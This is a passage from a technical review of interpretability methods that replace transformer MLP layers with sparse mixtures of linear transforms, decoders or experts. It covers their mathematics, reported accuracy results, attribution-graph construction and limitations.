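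φ(z_t) U_t V_t + φ'(z_t) (U_t V_t x) e_tᵀ = U_t [φ(z_t) V_t + φ'(z_t) (V_t x) e_tᵀ]

The rank of the whole Jacobian can be as high as the total rank of the active transforms, capped at the width of the residual stream. A skip transcoder can also have a full-rank Jacobian, but a MOLT can switch between high-rank maps as the context changes.

With a ReLU gate, a MOLT is piecewise quadratic, as a ReLU-gated MLP layer is. Between the boundaries e_t · x = b_t, the output is a sum of products

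(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

of two linear functions of x. The layer becomes linear only if we hold the gates at their recorded values, as we do with attention weights. Its Jacobian is then Σ_t g_t U_t V_t, without the terms for the gates' derivatives.

The fixed-gate Jacobian omits the gate term, which matters more when the gates are barely open. On the test task with c = 1 and the example vector u, the transform term has a Frobenius norm of 2 and the gate term a norm of 0.97, so the fixed-gate Jacobian over all five inputs has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the full one. With c = 0.1, the transform term's norm falls to 0.2 while the gate term's stays at 0.97, and the cosine similarity falls to 0.20. A barely open gate contributes little to the output, but a small change to the gate can affect the output more than the transform's response to u does.

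### Results on two models

Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They paired each MOLT with a transcoder that had the same number of parameters. They increased the number of training steps in proportion to parameter count, so doubling the parameters quadrupled the training compute.

At any given L0, MOLTs had a much lower reconstruction error than transcoders with the same number of parameters. The smallest MOLTs also had a better trade-off between error and L0 than transcoders with about 10 million features, which were trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Under the scaling rule, that means 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as many training steps, so the smallest MOLTs had roughly 3,800 transforms. The transcoders' results, unlike the MOLTs', seemed to level off at the largest sizes, though the researchers say this may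 only reflect poor tuning.

Small differences in training are unlikely to explain a gap this large. But L0 favours the MOLT because it counts a rank-512 transform as one unit. The MOLT's transforms have an average rank of about 83, so 20 active transforms drawn at random would have a total rank of about 1,650, compared with at most 20 for a transcoder with 20 active features. The actual total is probably higher, because Lindsey and colleagues found that high-rank transforms tend to be active more often. The comparison therefore controls for the number of stored parameters and active units, but not for how much computation the active units perform.

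The error measure also doesn't show how much the model's predictions change. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this for transcoders, but no comparable test of MOLTs exists.

Lindsey and colleagues measured Jacobian alignment on a different model, the 18-layer one that Ameisen and colleagues built for circuit tracing, again matching parameter counts. At the same L0, MOLTs aligned substantially better with the original MLP layer, and the alignment was more stable as size increased. Lindsey and colleagues haven't repeated the analysis on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so no model has both reconstruction and alignment results.

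They attribute part of the difference to the transcoder's rank limit, which is plausible. Two comparisons would help separate the effect of higher rank from that of choosing the right transforms for each input: one with skip transcoders, and one with a transcoder whose number of active features matches the total rank of the MOLT's active transforms.

### When a transform is active, and what it does

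A researcher has to explain both when a transform is active and what its matrix does. The first is easier, because one can collect the texts on which the gate opens and look for a pattern, as with transcoder features. Lindsey and colleagues found transforms in early layers that select for particular tokens, while the conditions in middle and later layers were more abstract and depended on context.

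High-rank transforms activate more often, but their activation conditions seemed just as interpretable. One activates on full stops and another on Spanish text. These observations are informal, unlike the blind ratings that Dunefsky and colleagues collected for transcoders.

The effect of the matrix was harder to explain. The researchers trained one SAE on the residual stream before the MOLT layer and another on the stream just after it. For a source feature with decoder direction d_s and a target feature with encoder direction q, the strength of their connection through transform t is

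q · U_t V_t d_s

They listed the pairs with the strongest connections and found the lists hard to interpret. They suspect interference, which also affects the raw weights between transcoder features. The problem is severe because two SAEs with 100,000 features each give 10 billion pairs for every transform. If the connections were independent draws from a normal distribution, the strongest would typically lie more than six standard deviations from the mean. A very strong connection is therefore weak evidence that the two features are related.

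Most of those pairs are never active together while the transform's gate is open. Lindsey and colleagues had more success when they looked only at features and transforms active on a particular prompt, which excludes these pairs.

### Attribution with labelled edges

Transforms have no fixed decoder direction, so they can't serve as nodes in an attribution graph the way transcoder features do. Lindsey and colleagues instead use SAE features as nodes and label each edge with the transforms that carried it.

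Suppose the SAE describes the stream before the layer as

x = Σ_s a_s d_s + δ

where δ is the SAE's own reconstruction error. (Its constant bias is omitted here.) After the layer, the stream is x + f(x) + ε(x). With the gates and the normalization factor held fixed, the edge from feature s to a target with encoder direction q is

A(s→q) = a_s q · d_s + Σ_t g_t a_s q · U_t V_t d_s

The term a_s q · d_s is the part that bypasses the MLP layer, and each term in the sum is the part carried by one transform. Lindsey and colleagues compare transforms to attention heads, and the formulas are similar, with the gate in place of the attention weight.

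The labels can reveal contributions that cancel in the total. Suppose a source feature is active at 2 and has a direct weight of 0.1, so it contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 directly. One transform has a gate of 0.5 and a connection strength of 1.2, so it adds 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2. Another has a gate of 3 and a strength of −0.2, so it adds 2 × 3 × (−0.2) = −1.2. The total edge is 0.2, the same as if neither transform existed. Removing only one of the transforms would have a large effect that couldn't be predicted from the total.

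Attribution stays linear in the source features and remains computationally feasible. One backward pass per target still gives the total edges. The labels require a separate calculation for each active transform, so 100 source features and 20 active transforms give up to 2,000 labelled contributions to each target. That number grows linearly with the number of source features, whereas the number of pair terms in a quadratic layer grows quadratically. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the resulting graphs are somewhat more unwieldy than those built from transcoders.

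The edges don't show why a gate opened. Suppose the Spanish-text transform turned a feature for the concept "large" into one that predicts "grande". The graph would show an edge between the two features, labelled with the transform, but no edge from the features that identify the text as Spanish. Freezing one factor of a bilinear layer hides the context in the same way.

A researcher could trace the gate separately, since its preactivation is also linear in the source features:

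z_t = Σ_s a_s d_s · e_t + δ · e_t − b_t

This takes one more backward pass for each active gate, but we can't add these contributions to the edges above because the gate and the transform's output are multiplied together. On the test task, the total would be twice the actual output. A graph could show gates as separate nodes, but it would then contain multiplications as well as sums.

Fixing the gates also limits what we can infer about the graphs from the Jacobian results. The alignment score compares the original layer's Jacobian with the MOLT's full Jacobian, which includes the derivatives of the gates, but the edges use only the fixed-gate part. A MOLT could therefore have a high alignment score partly because its gates respond correctly to changes in the input, which the edges don't include.

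The error term changes as well. A lower MOLT error makes ε smaller, but the SAE's error δ now also enters the graph. Its contribution to the target is

q · δ + Σ_t g_t q · U_t V_t δ

so the transforms pass the unexplained part of the input on to later features. A graph of transcoder features has no SAE error. MOLT graphs therefore might not explain a larger share of the model's behaviour, even though the MOLT imitates the MLP layer better. Completeness and replacement scores would help to answer this, but Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs only qualitatively.

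### Transforms with unclear roles

Lindsey and colleagues report that some transforms in these graphs perform interpretable computations, turning input features into related output features. Other transforms were harder to understand. Many edges passed through transforms that select for common key words such as "is" or "Assistant". Knowing that a transform is active on "is" reveals little about what it does there, because a model may perform many different operations on such a word and a high-rank transform can implement several of them.

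Some transforms seemed redundant. In one case, a "Paris" feature received input from a "France" feature through a transform that was itself active on "France", so the transform's label only repeated what the source feature already showed.

The MOLT formula may explain this. A transcoder can represent this kind of association with one feature that detects France and writes a fixed vector for Paris. A transform can't write a fixed vector, so it has to construct Paris from something in its input, and the France feature is an obvious candidate. If the gate and the matrix both read this feature, the output grows roughly with the square of its activation. Transcoder features may therefore be better than transforms for simple associations, and worse for operations that apply to many different inputs.

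### Splitting SAE errors into feature-transform pairs

Lindsey and colleagues also propose using transforms to explain what an SAE leaves out. An SAE has a limited number of features and may have none for a rare concept. But the model might construct that concept by applying a common transform to a common feature. If so, the SAE's error at the next layer would contain the output of that transform applied to that feature.

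The algebra is straightforward if we hold the next SAE's set of active features fixed. Its reconstruction is then a linear function of the stream plus a constant, and so is its error. Let M be the matrix that maps the stream to the error, again leaving out the constant. Substituting the expression for the stream after the MOLT layer gives

δ_next = Σ_s a_s M d_s + Σ_s Σ_t g_t a_s M U_t V_t d_s + remainder

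The double sum has one vector for each pair of an active feature and an active transform. The single sum contains the parts of the source features that bypass the layer. The remainder is the previous SAE's error, passed through the layer, plus the MOLT's error.

In an attribution graph, such a pair would form an edge that passes through transforms in two or more consecutive layers, with no SAE feature in between. The number of possible chains multiplies with each layer, so with 20 active transforms in each of three layers, an edge could pass through 8,000 chains.

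Lindsey and colleagues haven't tested the idea. The algebra guarantees that the error can be split this way, but not that the individual pairs mean anything. The evidence would be stronger if a few pairs accounted for most of the error on a given token, if they corresponded to recognizable concepts, and if removing them from the model had the predicted effect.

### Implementations and later work

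As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the MOLT results. Open-source code is available in *Llamascopium*, a library from the research group OpenMOSS that also supports SAEs and cross-layer transcoders. Users can combine each design with different activation functions, including ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, and different sparsity penalties.

*Crosslayer Transcoder*, a repository by the GitHub user Goreg12345, also implements MOLTs. The project is at an early stage. Its documentation includes no results for MOLTs, and its example configurations cover only cross-layer and ordinary transcoders. The code records KL divergence and the accuracy of the model with the replacement in place, so researchers could use it to test how MOLTs affect an open model's predictions.

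Lindsey and colleagues wrote that something like a MOLT would probably be necessary to efficiently capture everything in the MLP layers of the largest models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a follow-up, and its *Transformer Circuits Thread* listed none through November 2025. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use a related technique for a different purpose, reading out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. They fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster of a layer's activations, then combine the Jacobians into a single linear map, so the result doesn't switch between maps as a MOLT does.

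Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

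## Mixture of Decoders

The Mixture of Decoders (MxD), like the MOLT, applies a few gated linear maps to each token. Unlike a MOLT's transforms, these maps are all full-rank, rescaled versions of one shared matrix. Oldfield and coauthors presented it at NeurIPS 2025. MxDs imitate MLP layers much more accurately than transcoders with the same number of parameters, but their maps act on a dense hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's, which probably accounts for much of the accuracy and complicates attribution.

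### Experts that share a decoder

An MxD computes

MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n W_nᵀ z

from the two vectors

z = φ(Eᵀx)

a = TopK(Gᵀx)

The vector z contains H hidden units, which match the original MLP layer's in number and activation function φ and are not constrained to be sparse. The vector a contains N gates, of which all but the K largest are zero. Each gate controls one expert, an H×O matrix W_n that maps the hidden units to an output of width O. An ordinary MLP layer has one such matrix, its decoder, while an MxD has tens of thousands and adds up the outputs of K of them.

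For Llama-3.2-3B, Oldfield and coauthors used 86,015 experts, with H = 8,192 and O = 3,072. Storing every expert separately would take NHO numbers, or about 2.16 trillion, which is hundreds of times as many as the whole model has. They avoid this by building row h of expert n as the entry-by-entry product c_n ⊙ d_h. The vector d_h is row h of a matrix D that all experts share, and c_n is a vector of O scale factors that belongs to expert n. In matrix form,

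W_n = D diag(c_n)

so each expert multiplies the columns of D by its own scale factors. The experts now take O·(N + H) numbers, or about 289 million for Llama-3.2-3B. The gates and the encoder bring the total to 604 million.

Each expert has the same rank as D as long as none of its scale factors is zero, because diag(c_n) is then invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank. Consistent with this, the first 2,000 experts in trained MxDs with K = 32 had on average 99% of the maximum possible rank in all four models tested.

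The computer never has to build the matrices W_n. The transpose of diag(c_n) is the same matrix, so expert n outputs c_n ⊙ (Dᵀz). The factor Dᵀz is the same for every expert and comes out of the sum:

Σ_n a_n c_n ⊙ (Dᵀz) = (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

where row n of C is c_n. In a benchmark with equal parameter counts, an MxD took 1.46 milliseconds per batch and a transcoder-style layer took 1.39.

For models with gated MLP layers, the MxD uses gated hidden units as well:

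z = ψ(E_GLUᵀx) ⊙ (Eᵀx)

Here ψ is the original layer's gate function, such as Swish, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

The short form of the computation also shows how similar the experts are. Dᵀz is the output of an ordinary dense MLP layer, and the K active experts together supply one scale factor for each of its coordinates. An expert can amplify, shrink or flip the sign of a coordinate, but it can't make that coordinate depend on different hidden units. In Llama-3.2-3B, each expert has 6,144 parameters of its own, half for its gate and half for its scale factors. A transcoder feature has the same number, while a rank-32 MOLT transform of the same width would have about 200,000.

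### One expert for the test task

An MxD can solve the test task with a single expert and eight hidden units, GELU(u_i) and GELU(−u_i) for each entry of u. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, defined as GELU(y) = yΦ(y), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Since Φ(y) + Φ(−y) = 1,

GELU(u_i) − GELU(−u_i) = u_i [Φ(u_i) + Φ(−u_i)] = u_i

Let D map GELU(u_i) to r_i, column i of the rotation R, and GELU(−u_i) to −r_i. Since GELU(u_i) − GELU(−u_i) = u_i, Dᵀz equals Ru on every input. The expert's gate reads the context c, and its scale factors are all 1, so the output is c · Ru. The replacement is exact, with an FVU of 0 and a Jacobian alignment of 1. For example, when u_2 = −0.2, the two hidden units are −0.084 and 0.116, and their difference is −0.2.

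The L0 is 0.1 if we count only experts, the same as for the MOLT. But the eight hidden units are nonzero on almost every input, including the 90% on which the output is zero, so counting them as well gives an L0 of about 8.1.

The rotation is also in the shared matrix D, and the expert only switches it on. Suppose a second context required a different rotation that sends (u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) to (u₃, u₄, −u₁, −u₂). The first output would have to be −u₂ in one context and u₃ in the other, and rescaling can't turn −u₂ into u₃. A MOLT would add a second transform. An MxD could make its hidden units respond to the context, as the eight-feature ReLU solution does, but then the dense layer would do the switching and the experts would be unnecessary.

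An earlier design, the mixture of vectors, scales the hidden units instead of the outputs, with W_n = diag(c_n) D. One expert could select the hidden units that compute the first rotation, and another could select those that compute the second. Oldfield and coauthors prefer to scale the outputs because an MLP layer usually has about four times as many hidden units as outputs. With the same number of parameters, an MxD can therefore have about four times as many experts.

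### Accuracy on four models

Oldfield and coauthors trained 108 transcoders, skip transcoders and MxDs with different values of K as replacement layers for four language models. They trained each layer on 480 million tokens of web text. The MxDs had as many parameters as the transcoders, and the skip transcoders had slightly more because of their linear path.

| Model | Parameters per MxD | Transcoder features | MxD hidden units | MxD experts |
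|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37.7 million | 24,576 | 3,072 | 21,490 |
| Pythia-410m | 67.1 million | 32,768 | 4,096 | 28,658 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 268 million | 65,536 | 8,192 | 57,330 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 604 million | 98,304 | 8,192 | 86,015 |

With an MxD in place of the MLP layer, the model's cross-entropy was lower than with either kind of transcoder at every value of K. Cross-entropy also changed little with K, so an MxD with few active experts did nearly as well as one with many. The researchers measured reconstruction with a normalized error, which is similar to FVU but divides by the size of the true output. At the smallest values of K, the MxDs' error was as low as a tenth of the transcoders'.

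They also compared the three designs on one layer of a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, with K = 32 and a shorter training run. The normalized errors were:

| Training steps | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | MxD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.147 | 0.128 | 0.098 |
| 30,000 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 0.093 |
| 50,000 | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.069 |

After 50,000 steps, the MxD's error was 42% lower than the transcoder's. The skip transcoder achieved about half of this improvement with one fixed linear map. All three errors were still falling, so the final differences may be larger or smaller.

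Another test compared the models' generated text. The researchers took the first four words of 512 documents, let the original model write 16 more tokens, and checked how long the altered model's text stayed identical. MxDs matched the original far more often than the other replacements did. The paper prints the results for the first eight prompts. On Pythia-410m, the printed text was identical to the original's for seven prompts with the MxD, three with the transcoder and one with the skip transcoder. On GPT-2, the counts were four, zero and one.

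The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they can't give error bars. But MxDs performed best on all of the models, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How much the dense hidden units contribute

These comparisons compare K experts with K transcoder features but don't count the MxD's hidden units, thousands of which contribute on every token. An MxD could copy the original layer exactly with K = 1, which would give an FVU of 0 but explain nothing. It would use the original layer's weights for its encoder and D, hold one gate at 1 with a bias, and set all of that expert's scale factors to 1. A low error at a low K is therefore weak evidence that the experts have captured the layer's computation.

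Training doesn't start from such a copy, because Oldfield and coauthors initialize D to zero and the encoder at random. Still, several of their results suggest that much of the layer's accuracy comes from the hidden units. On GPT-2 and the Pythia models, using the original GELU instead of ReLU as the activation function cut the error by up to half. On Llama-3.2-3B, gated hidden units like the original's gave an error almost ten times lower than plain ReLU or GELU units. The number and form of the experts' gates were similar in these runs, so the differences must come mainly from z.

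K has only a small effect on cross-entropy, which also suggests that the experts don't account for most of the MxD's accuracy. If they did, using fewer of them should reduce accuracy more. A direct test would be to train a dense layer of the original width on the same tokens, without experts, and compare its error with the MxD's, but the paper doesn't report this control.

One expert in each of these models may be acting as a dense layer. The researchers found that a single expert had the largest gate on every token of their example prompt. They call it a shared expert and compare it to the linear path of a skip transcoder. It performs a common transformation, which leaves the other K − 1 experts free to specialize.

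To check whether the shared expert had just copied the original decoder, they measured the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two matrices in a GPT-2 MxD with K = 64. It was 208, and they concluded that the expert had learned something else. This test can't rule out a copy, though, because changing the order of the hidden units reorders the decoder's rows without affecting the layer's output, and nothing pushes an encoder trained from random weights toward the original order. Comparing the outputs of the two layers would avoid this problem.

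Varying K during training can prevent a shared expert from forming. When K was drawn at random between 16 and 48 at each step, instead of being fixed at 32, the dominant expert largely disappeared in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, and the error increased only slightly. The main results use the models trained with fixed K, which have shared experts.

### What the experts respond to

Oldfield and coauthors tested how interpretable the experts are by classifying text with single units. They used 24 tasks about whole passages, such as identifying a news topic, a programming language or a person's profession, and ten about individual people's surnames. For each task they chose the 100 units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, trained a classifier on each unit alone, and kept the best score. MxD experts scored about as well as transcoder features on the passages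 and slightly worse on the surnames.

The classifiers used the gates' values before TopK, which are linear functions of the input that a transcoder computes in the same way. Good scores show that some of these functions track recognizable concepts, but not that the corresponding expert is active only when the concept is present, or that its scale factors do anything related to the concept.

The steering experiments come closer to testing the experts' effects. To steer with a transcoder feature, the researchers add a multiple of its decoder direction to the layer's output:

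y + λ d_n

For an MxD they add a multiple of the expert's output:

y + λ W_nᵀz

They set λ to 100, steered with each of the first 100 units in turn, and generated ten continuations of "Let's talk about" for each unit. Two language models then rated how much the ten texts had in common and how fluent they were. MxDs and transcoders showed a similar trade-off between the two ratings.

A high rating for shared content shows that the unit changes the output consistently. But the raters never saw the texts that activate the unit, so they couldn't judge whether its effect matched what activates it. The researchers also warn against reading much into the absolute scores, since language models aren't always reliable judges.

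The researchers looked at the first nine experts in two of the models and found what they describe as moderate specialization. In Pythia-410m, some experts responded to online games or abbreviations, and in GPT-2 some responded to punctuation, names or months. Very few of the MxDs' many experts were inactive throughout.

### Attribution through a dense layer

Unlike a MOLT, an MxD stays nonlinear when we fix its gates. Write m for the combined scale factors Cᵀa, recorded on the prompt. The layer is then

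f(x) = m ⊙ [Dᵀ φ(Eᵀx)]

which is a dense MLP layer with rescaled outputs. Edges between features on either side of it need a further approximation.

One option is to freeze the hidden units too. GELU(y) is y multiplied by Φ(y), so we can record Φ(y) for each hidden unit and treat it as a constant. With a_s and d_s for the activation and decoder direction of a source feature and q for the encoder direction of a target, the edge through the layer becomes

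a_s q · [m ⊙ Dᵀ diag(Φ(y)) Eᵀd_s]

where y = Eᵀx. These edges and the corresponding contributions of any error terms and biases sum to the exact output along q, and one backward pass per target still computes them all. In a gated layer, we can freeze ψ(E_GLUᵀx) in the same way.

Another option is to use each hidden unit's slope, as the Jacobian does. The two methods can give an edge opposite signs. At y = −1, a GELU unit's output is −0.16. The recorded factor Φ(y) is 0.16, but the slope is −0.08, because GELU dips below zero before it flattens out. A source that adds 0.5 to y gets a contribution of 0.08 using the recorded factor and −0.04 using the slope.

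The larger problem is that neither method needs an MxD. Freezing the neurons of the original MLP layer also gives linear edges, with no training and no error term. In both cases, the graph leaves thousands of frozen values unexplained at every position.

What an MxD adds is a division of the output among experts. With z held fixed, expert n contributes

a_n q · (c_n ⊙ Dᵀz)

to the target, and the K contributions sum to the exact output along q. As with a MOLT, a researcher can also trace each gate back to the source features. A graph with experts as nodes would have edges into the gates and edges out of the experts. But the weight of an outgoing edge depends on z and changes from prompt to prompt, so there is no fixed connection between an expert and a later feature. The graph also has to treat z as given, even though the source features help to determine it.

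A more accurate layer shrinks the error term ε, but with an MxD, some of what used to be in the error node moves into the dense hidden units, and nothing in the training makes those units easier to interpret than the original neurons. Oldfield and coauthors don't build attribution graphs or report Jacobian alignment. An MxD might well have high alignment, since its Jacobian can have full rank, but a copy of the original layer would too.

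### Shared full-rank or independent low-rank transforms

Oldfield and coauthors argue that whole sublayers are a better unit of interpretation than single neurons because they make accurate replacements possible. They suggest that low rank limits a transcoder's accuracy, and that a replacement that reconstructs the layer poorly may miss important parts of its behaviour. They treat low reconstruction error as some evidence that the experts together do what the original layer does. An accurate replacement could also stay in the model permanently, so researchers could study and steer the computation the model actually uses. This would take more memory, since the MxD for Llama-3.2-3B has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces.

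They expect the experts to specialize because each learns only from the tokens on which it is active. With the shared factorization, an expert's gate and scale factors still learn only from those tokens, but D learns from every token.

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the MOLT independently, suspect that low-rank transforms are more likely to have interpretable, tightly scoped roles. The form of an MxD expert gives some support to this view. For a target direction q, the expert's contribution is proportional to

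q · (c_n ⊙ Dᵀz) = (q ⊙ c_n) · (Dᵀz)

so the expert makes the target read the dense layer's output along q ⊙ c_n instead of q. To understand the effect, a researcher has to know what the dense layer computes along that new direction. The scale factors themselves are hard to read, because single coordinates of the residual stream don't generally correspond to concepts. A MOLT transform, by contrast, has its own input and output directions. Even so, some MOLT transforms had no clear role.

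An ablation by Oldfield and coauthors might seem to count against low rank. They replaced the MxD's experts with those of an earlier design, the μMoE, whose output is

W_out [(C a) ⊙ (D z)]

with C and D transposed relative to the MxD's. The product in brackets has R entries, and W_out maps them to the O outputs. If R equals O and W_out is the identity, the layer is an MxD. As they lowered R, the model's cross-entropy rose noticeably, even though a smaller R left room for more experts. The μMoEs still did far better than transcoders, which is further evidence that the dense hidden units matter.

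However, all the experts in a μMoE share W_out, so lowering R confines the whole layer's output to one R-dimensional space. MOLT transforms each have their own output space, and together they can span the entire residual stream. The ablation therefore shows that the layer as a whole needs nearly full rank, but not whether each expert does.

The μMoE formula also suggests extending the MxD by learning a full-size W_out, which would let the experts rescale learned directions instead of fixed coordinates. In Llama-3.2-3B this would add only about 9.4 million parameters, or 1.6%.

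Lindsey and colleagues say they aren't yet confident about the pros and cons of the two approaches and that comparing them will take more work. Neither group has published results for both designs on the same layer. Such a comparison would also need a dense layer with no experts as a control, because an MxD could otherwise be more accurate because of its hidden units alone.

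## Splitting an MLP into piecewise-linear experts

A Mixture of Decoders keeps a dense nonlinear layer underneath its experts. Another approach shrinks each expert to a single neuron and lets a router choose a few of them for each token. This draws on the fact that a ReLU layer is a linear map plus a constant within any small enough region of the input space. There are far too many regions to list, but different combinations of a few thousand experts might cover them. Boix-Adsera trained such experts to imitate existing MLP layers, and Schug (2026) built language models out of them in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*.

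### One linear map per region

Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A ReLU layer computes

MLP(x) = W_2 D(x) (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

D(x) changes only when a neuron crosses its threshold. These thresholds form flat boundaries that divide the input space into regions. D(x) is fixed within each region, so the layer applies one linear map and adds a constant. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using these regions to interpret networks. ReLU-gated layers are piecewise quadratic instead, and smooth activation functions blur the boundaries.

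With H neurons there are 2^H possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, though geometry rules some of them out. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the standard count for boundaries in general position in an n-dimensional space:

number of regions = Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(H, i)

Here C(H, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of H. The MLP layers of Pythia-410M have 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs. For a ReLU layer of that size, the formula lowers the total from about 10^1233 to about 10^999, which is still too many to list.

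But many regions may share one description. The eight-neuron ReLU solution to the test task has 256 possible on/off patterns, but only 146 correspond to actual regions, and the task's inputs reach only 17 of these. When c is 0, all neurons are off, which accounts for one region. The other 16 correspond to the possible signs of the four entries of u when c is 1. The output is Ru in all 16, so "apply R" and "output zero" describe all 17 regions.

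The regions of real layers don't group so neatly, but neighbouring regions resemble each other. Crossing one boundary switches one neuron on or off, which changes the linear map by a matrix of rank 1. Black and colleagues clustered the on-off patterns of GPT-2 small and found that many clusters had a clear meaning. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer collected synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials. They concede that, with this approach, a direction may keep its meaning only within a group of regions.

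Clustering also assigns each input to a single group. A mixture of experts is more flexible because several experts can be active at once. Choosing 8 experts out of 1,000 gives about 2 × 10^19 combinations, but a researcher has only 1,000 experts to describe.

Getting a linear map for one input is easy. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the gates, attention weights and normalization factors of ordinary language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model's output was then a linear function of the prompt's token vectors, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at standard numerical precision. But the matrices are different for every prompt, so a design with experts has to make the choice of map easier to understand, as well as become linear when its gates are fixed.

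### From sparse features to experts

Boix-Adsera's hypothesis is that the dense MLP layers of pretrained transformers already behave approximately like sparse mixtures of experts. An earlier method, *MoEfication* (2021), splits a layer's own neurons into groups that tend to be active together. Boix-Adsera instead trains new experts to reproduce the layer's output. The mixture computes

f(x) = Σ_i g_i(x) A_i σ(B_i x)

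Each expert is a small MLP with its own matrices A_i and B_i. The router gives each expert a score that is linear in x and keeps the k highest scores. A softmax turns these k scores into positive gates g_i that sum to 1, and the other experts' gates are zero.

The argument for the hypothesis starts from the success of SAEs, which suggests that each input is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose each input combines k directions v_i, all of length 1 and nearly perpendicular, and the layer to imitate is a linear map A. Give each direction an expert with one linear neuron:

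f_i(x) = k A v_i (v_i · x)

If the router selects the k directions present in x and gives each a gate of 1/k, the output is

f(x) = A Σ_i v_i (v_i · x) ≈ Ax

The sum nearly reproduces x because the directions hardly overlap. Only k neurons are active, even if A has full rank. In the extreme case where every input is one of d perpendicular unit vectors, the mixture can copy its input with one active neuron out of d, while a dense layer needs all d.

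Boix-Adsera expects the error from overlaps to shrink as 1/√d in a d-dimensional space, but the error also grows with the number of active directions. For 64 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the typical error is about a quarter of the input's length.

A second theorem covers polynomials. The expert for a direction models how that direction interacts with the rest of the input, and the number of neurons it needs depends on the rank of the interaction. On the test task, the context c interacts with u through the rotation R, which has rank 4. An expert for c could compute the four products with eight squaring neurons, two per product. The theorem isn't useful for a layer in which every feature has complicated interactions with many others.

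The construction fails when the inputs lack sparse structure. Boix-Adsera proves that for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction, a sparse mixture with equal gates cannot closely approximate even the identity map if it has fewer than d/2 active neurons and not too many combinations of experts. Among inputs routed to the same experts, the output depends on at most as many input directions as there are active neurons. The mixture therefore loses information about the other directions, and Gaussian inputs vary in all of them.

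### Training the experts

Boix-Adsera tested the hypothesis on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, layer 9 of Gemma 3 270M and layer 12 of Pythia-410M, using about 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each replacement had 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron MLPs as experts, whereas the proof for linear maps uses purely linear neurons. It also had a small dense MLP, active on every token, with as many neurons as there were active experts.

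The dense part improved the fit. With 256 active neurons, the replacement for Pythia-70M had an FVU of 0.0297 when all were experts and 0.0228 when half belonged to the dense MLP. The better version explained almost 98% of the variance with an eighth as many active neurons as the original layer's 2,048. This is a different comparison from the eightfold saving over dense replacements mentioned earlier, which was for Gemma and Pythia-410M.

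The count of active neurons excludes the router, which scores every expert. For Pythia-70M, Boix-Adsera compressed the input to 128 numbers before scoring, which also improved the fit. Scoring 100,000 experts still takes about 13 million multiplications per token, six times as many as the entire original MLP layer. The experts alone have about 102 million weights, more than the whole original model. The result is evidence of sparse structure, but it doesn't show that the replacement is smaller or requires less computation.

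The advantage over dense replacements largely disappears on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, so it doesn't come simply from having more experts to choose from.

This control doesn't show that the MLP's weights are organized into experts. The theorem for linear maps implies that any linear layer, even one with random weights, should be easy to imitate on sparse inputs. The paper doesn't report testing an untrained MLP on the same activations, which would help separate the structure of the inputs from that of the layer.

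The choice of layer makes this a serious concern. Balogh replaced the MLP in layer 12 of Pythia-410M with a single linear map, and perplexity rose by only 3.1%, the smallest increase among the six layers tested in that model. If both papers number layers the same way, Boix-Adsera's largest experiment imitated a layer whose nonlinearity has little effect on the model's predictions. Boix-Adsera measured only reconstruction error, so we don't know how the sparse replacements would affect those predictions, or whether the experts correspond to recognizable concepts.

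### Language models with linear neurons

Schug's layer, called sgatlin, replaces the MLP layers before training. It computes

f(x) = Σ_{i selected} g_i (w_i · x) p_i

Neuron i takes the dot product of the input with w_i and outputs a multiple of p_i, without applying an activation function. The layer developed from PEER, which He (2024) introduced in *Mixture of A Million Experts*. PEER also selects single-neuron experts, but it applies an activation function to each neuron and a softmax to the gates, both of which Schug removes.

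The router first compresses the input to a query of 128 numbers. The neurons are divided among 16 channels, and each channel has two lists of vectors called sub-keys. Each pair of sub-keys, one from each list, corresponds to one neuron. The neuron's score is the sum of the two sub-keys' dot products with the query, and this score is also its gate.

The router finds the eight highest-scoring neurons in a channel without scoring every neuron. It takes the eight best sub-keys from each list, forms the 64 possible pairs and keeps the best eight. This always finds the right eight, because if a neuron's first sub-key isn't among the best eight, then eight other neurons with the same second sub-key have higher scores. By Schug's scaling rule, a model with about 4 billion parameters has 160,000 neurons per layer. The router calculates 3,200 sub-key scores per layer and activates 128 neurons, or 0.08%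 of the layer's total.

The layer is linear in x when the gate values are fixed. When only the selection is fixed, sgatlin is a bilinear layer, because each gate is a linear function of x and each neuron multiplies its gate by another linear function of x, so the interaction matrices described earlier apply. Unlike the bilinear transcoders for Pythia-410m, it is sparse, but it is part of the model and doesn't imitate another layer.

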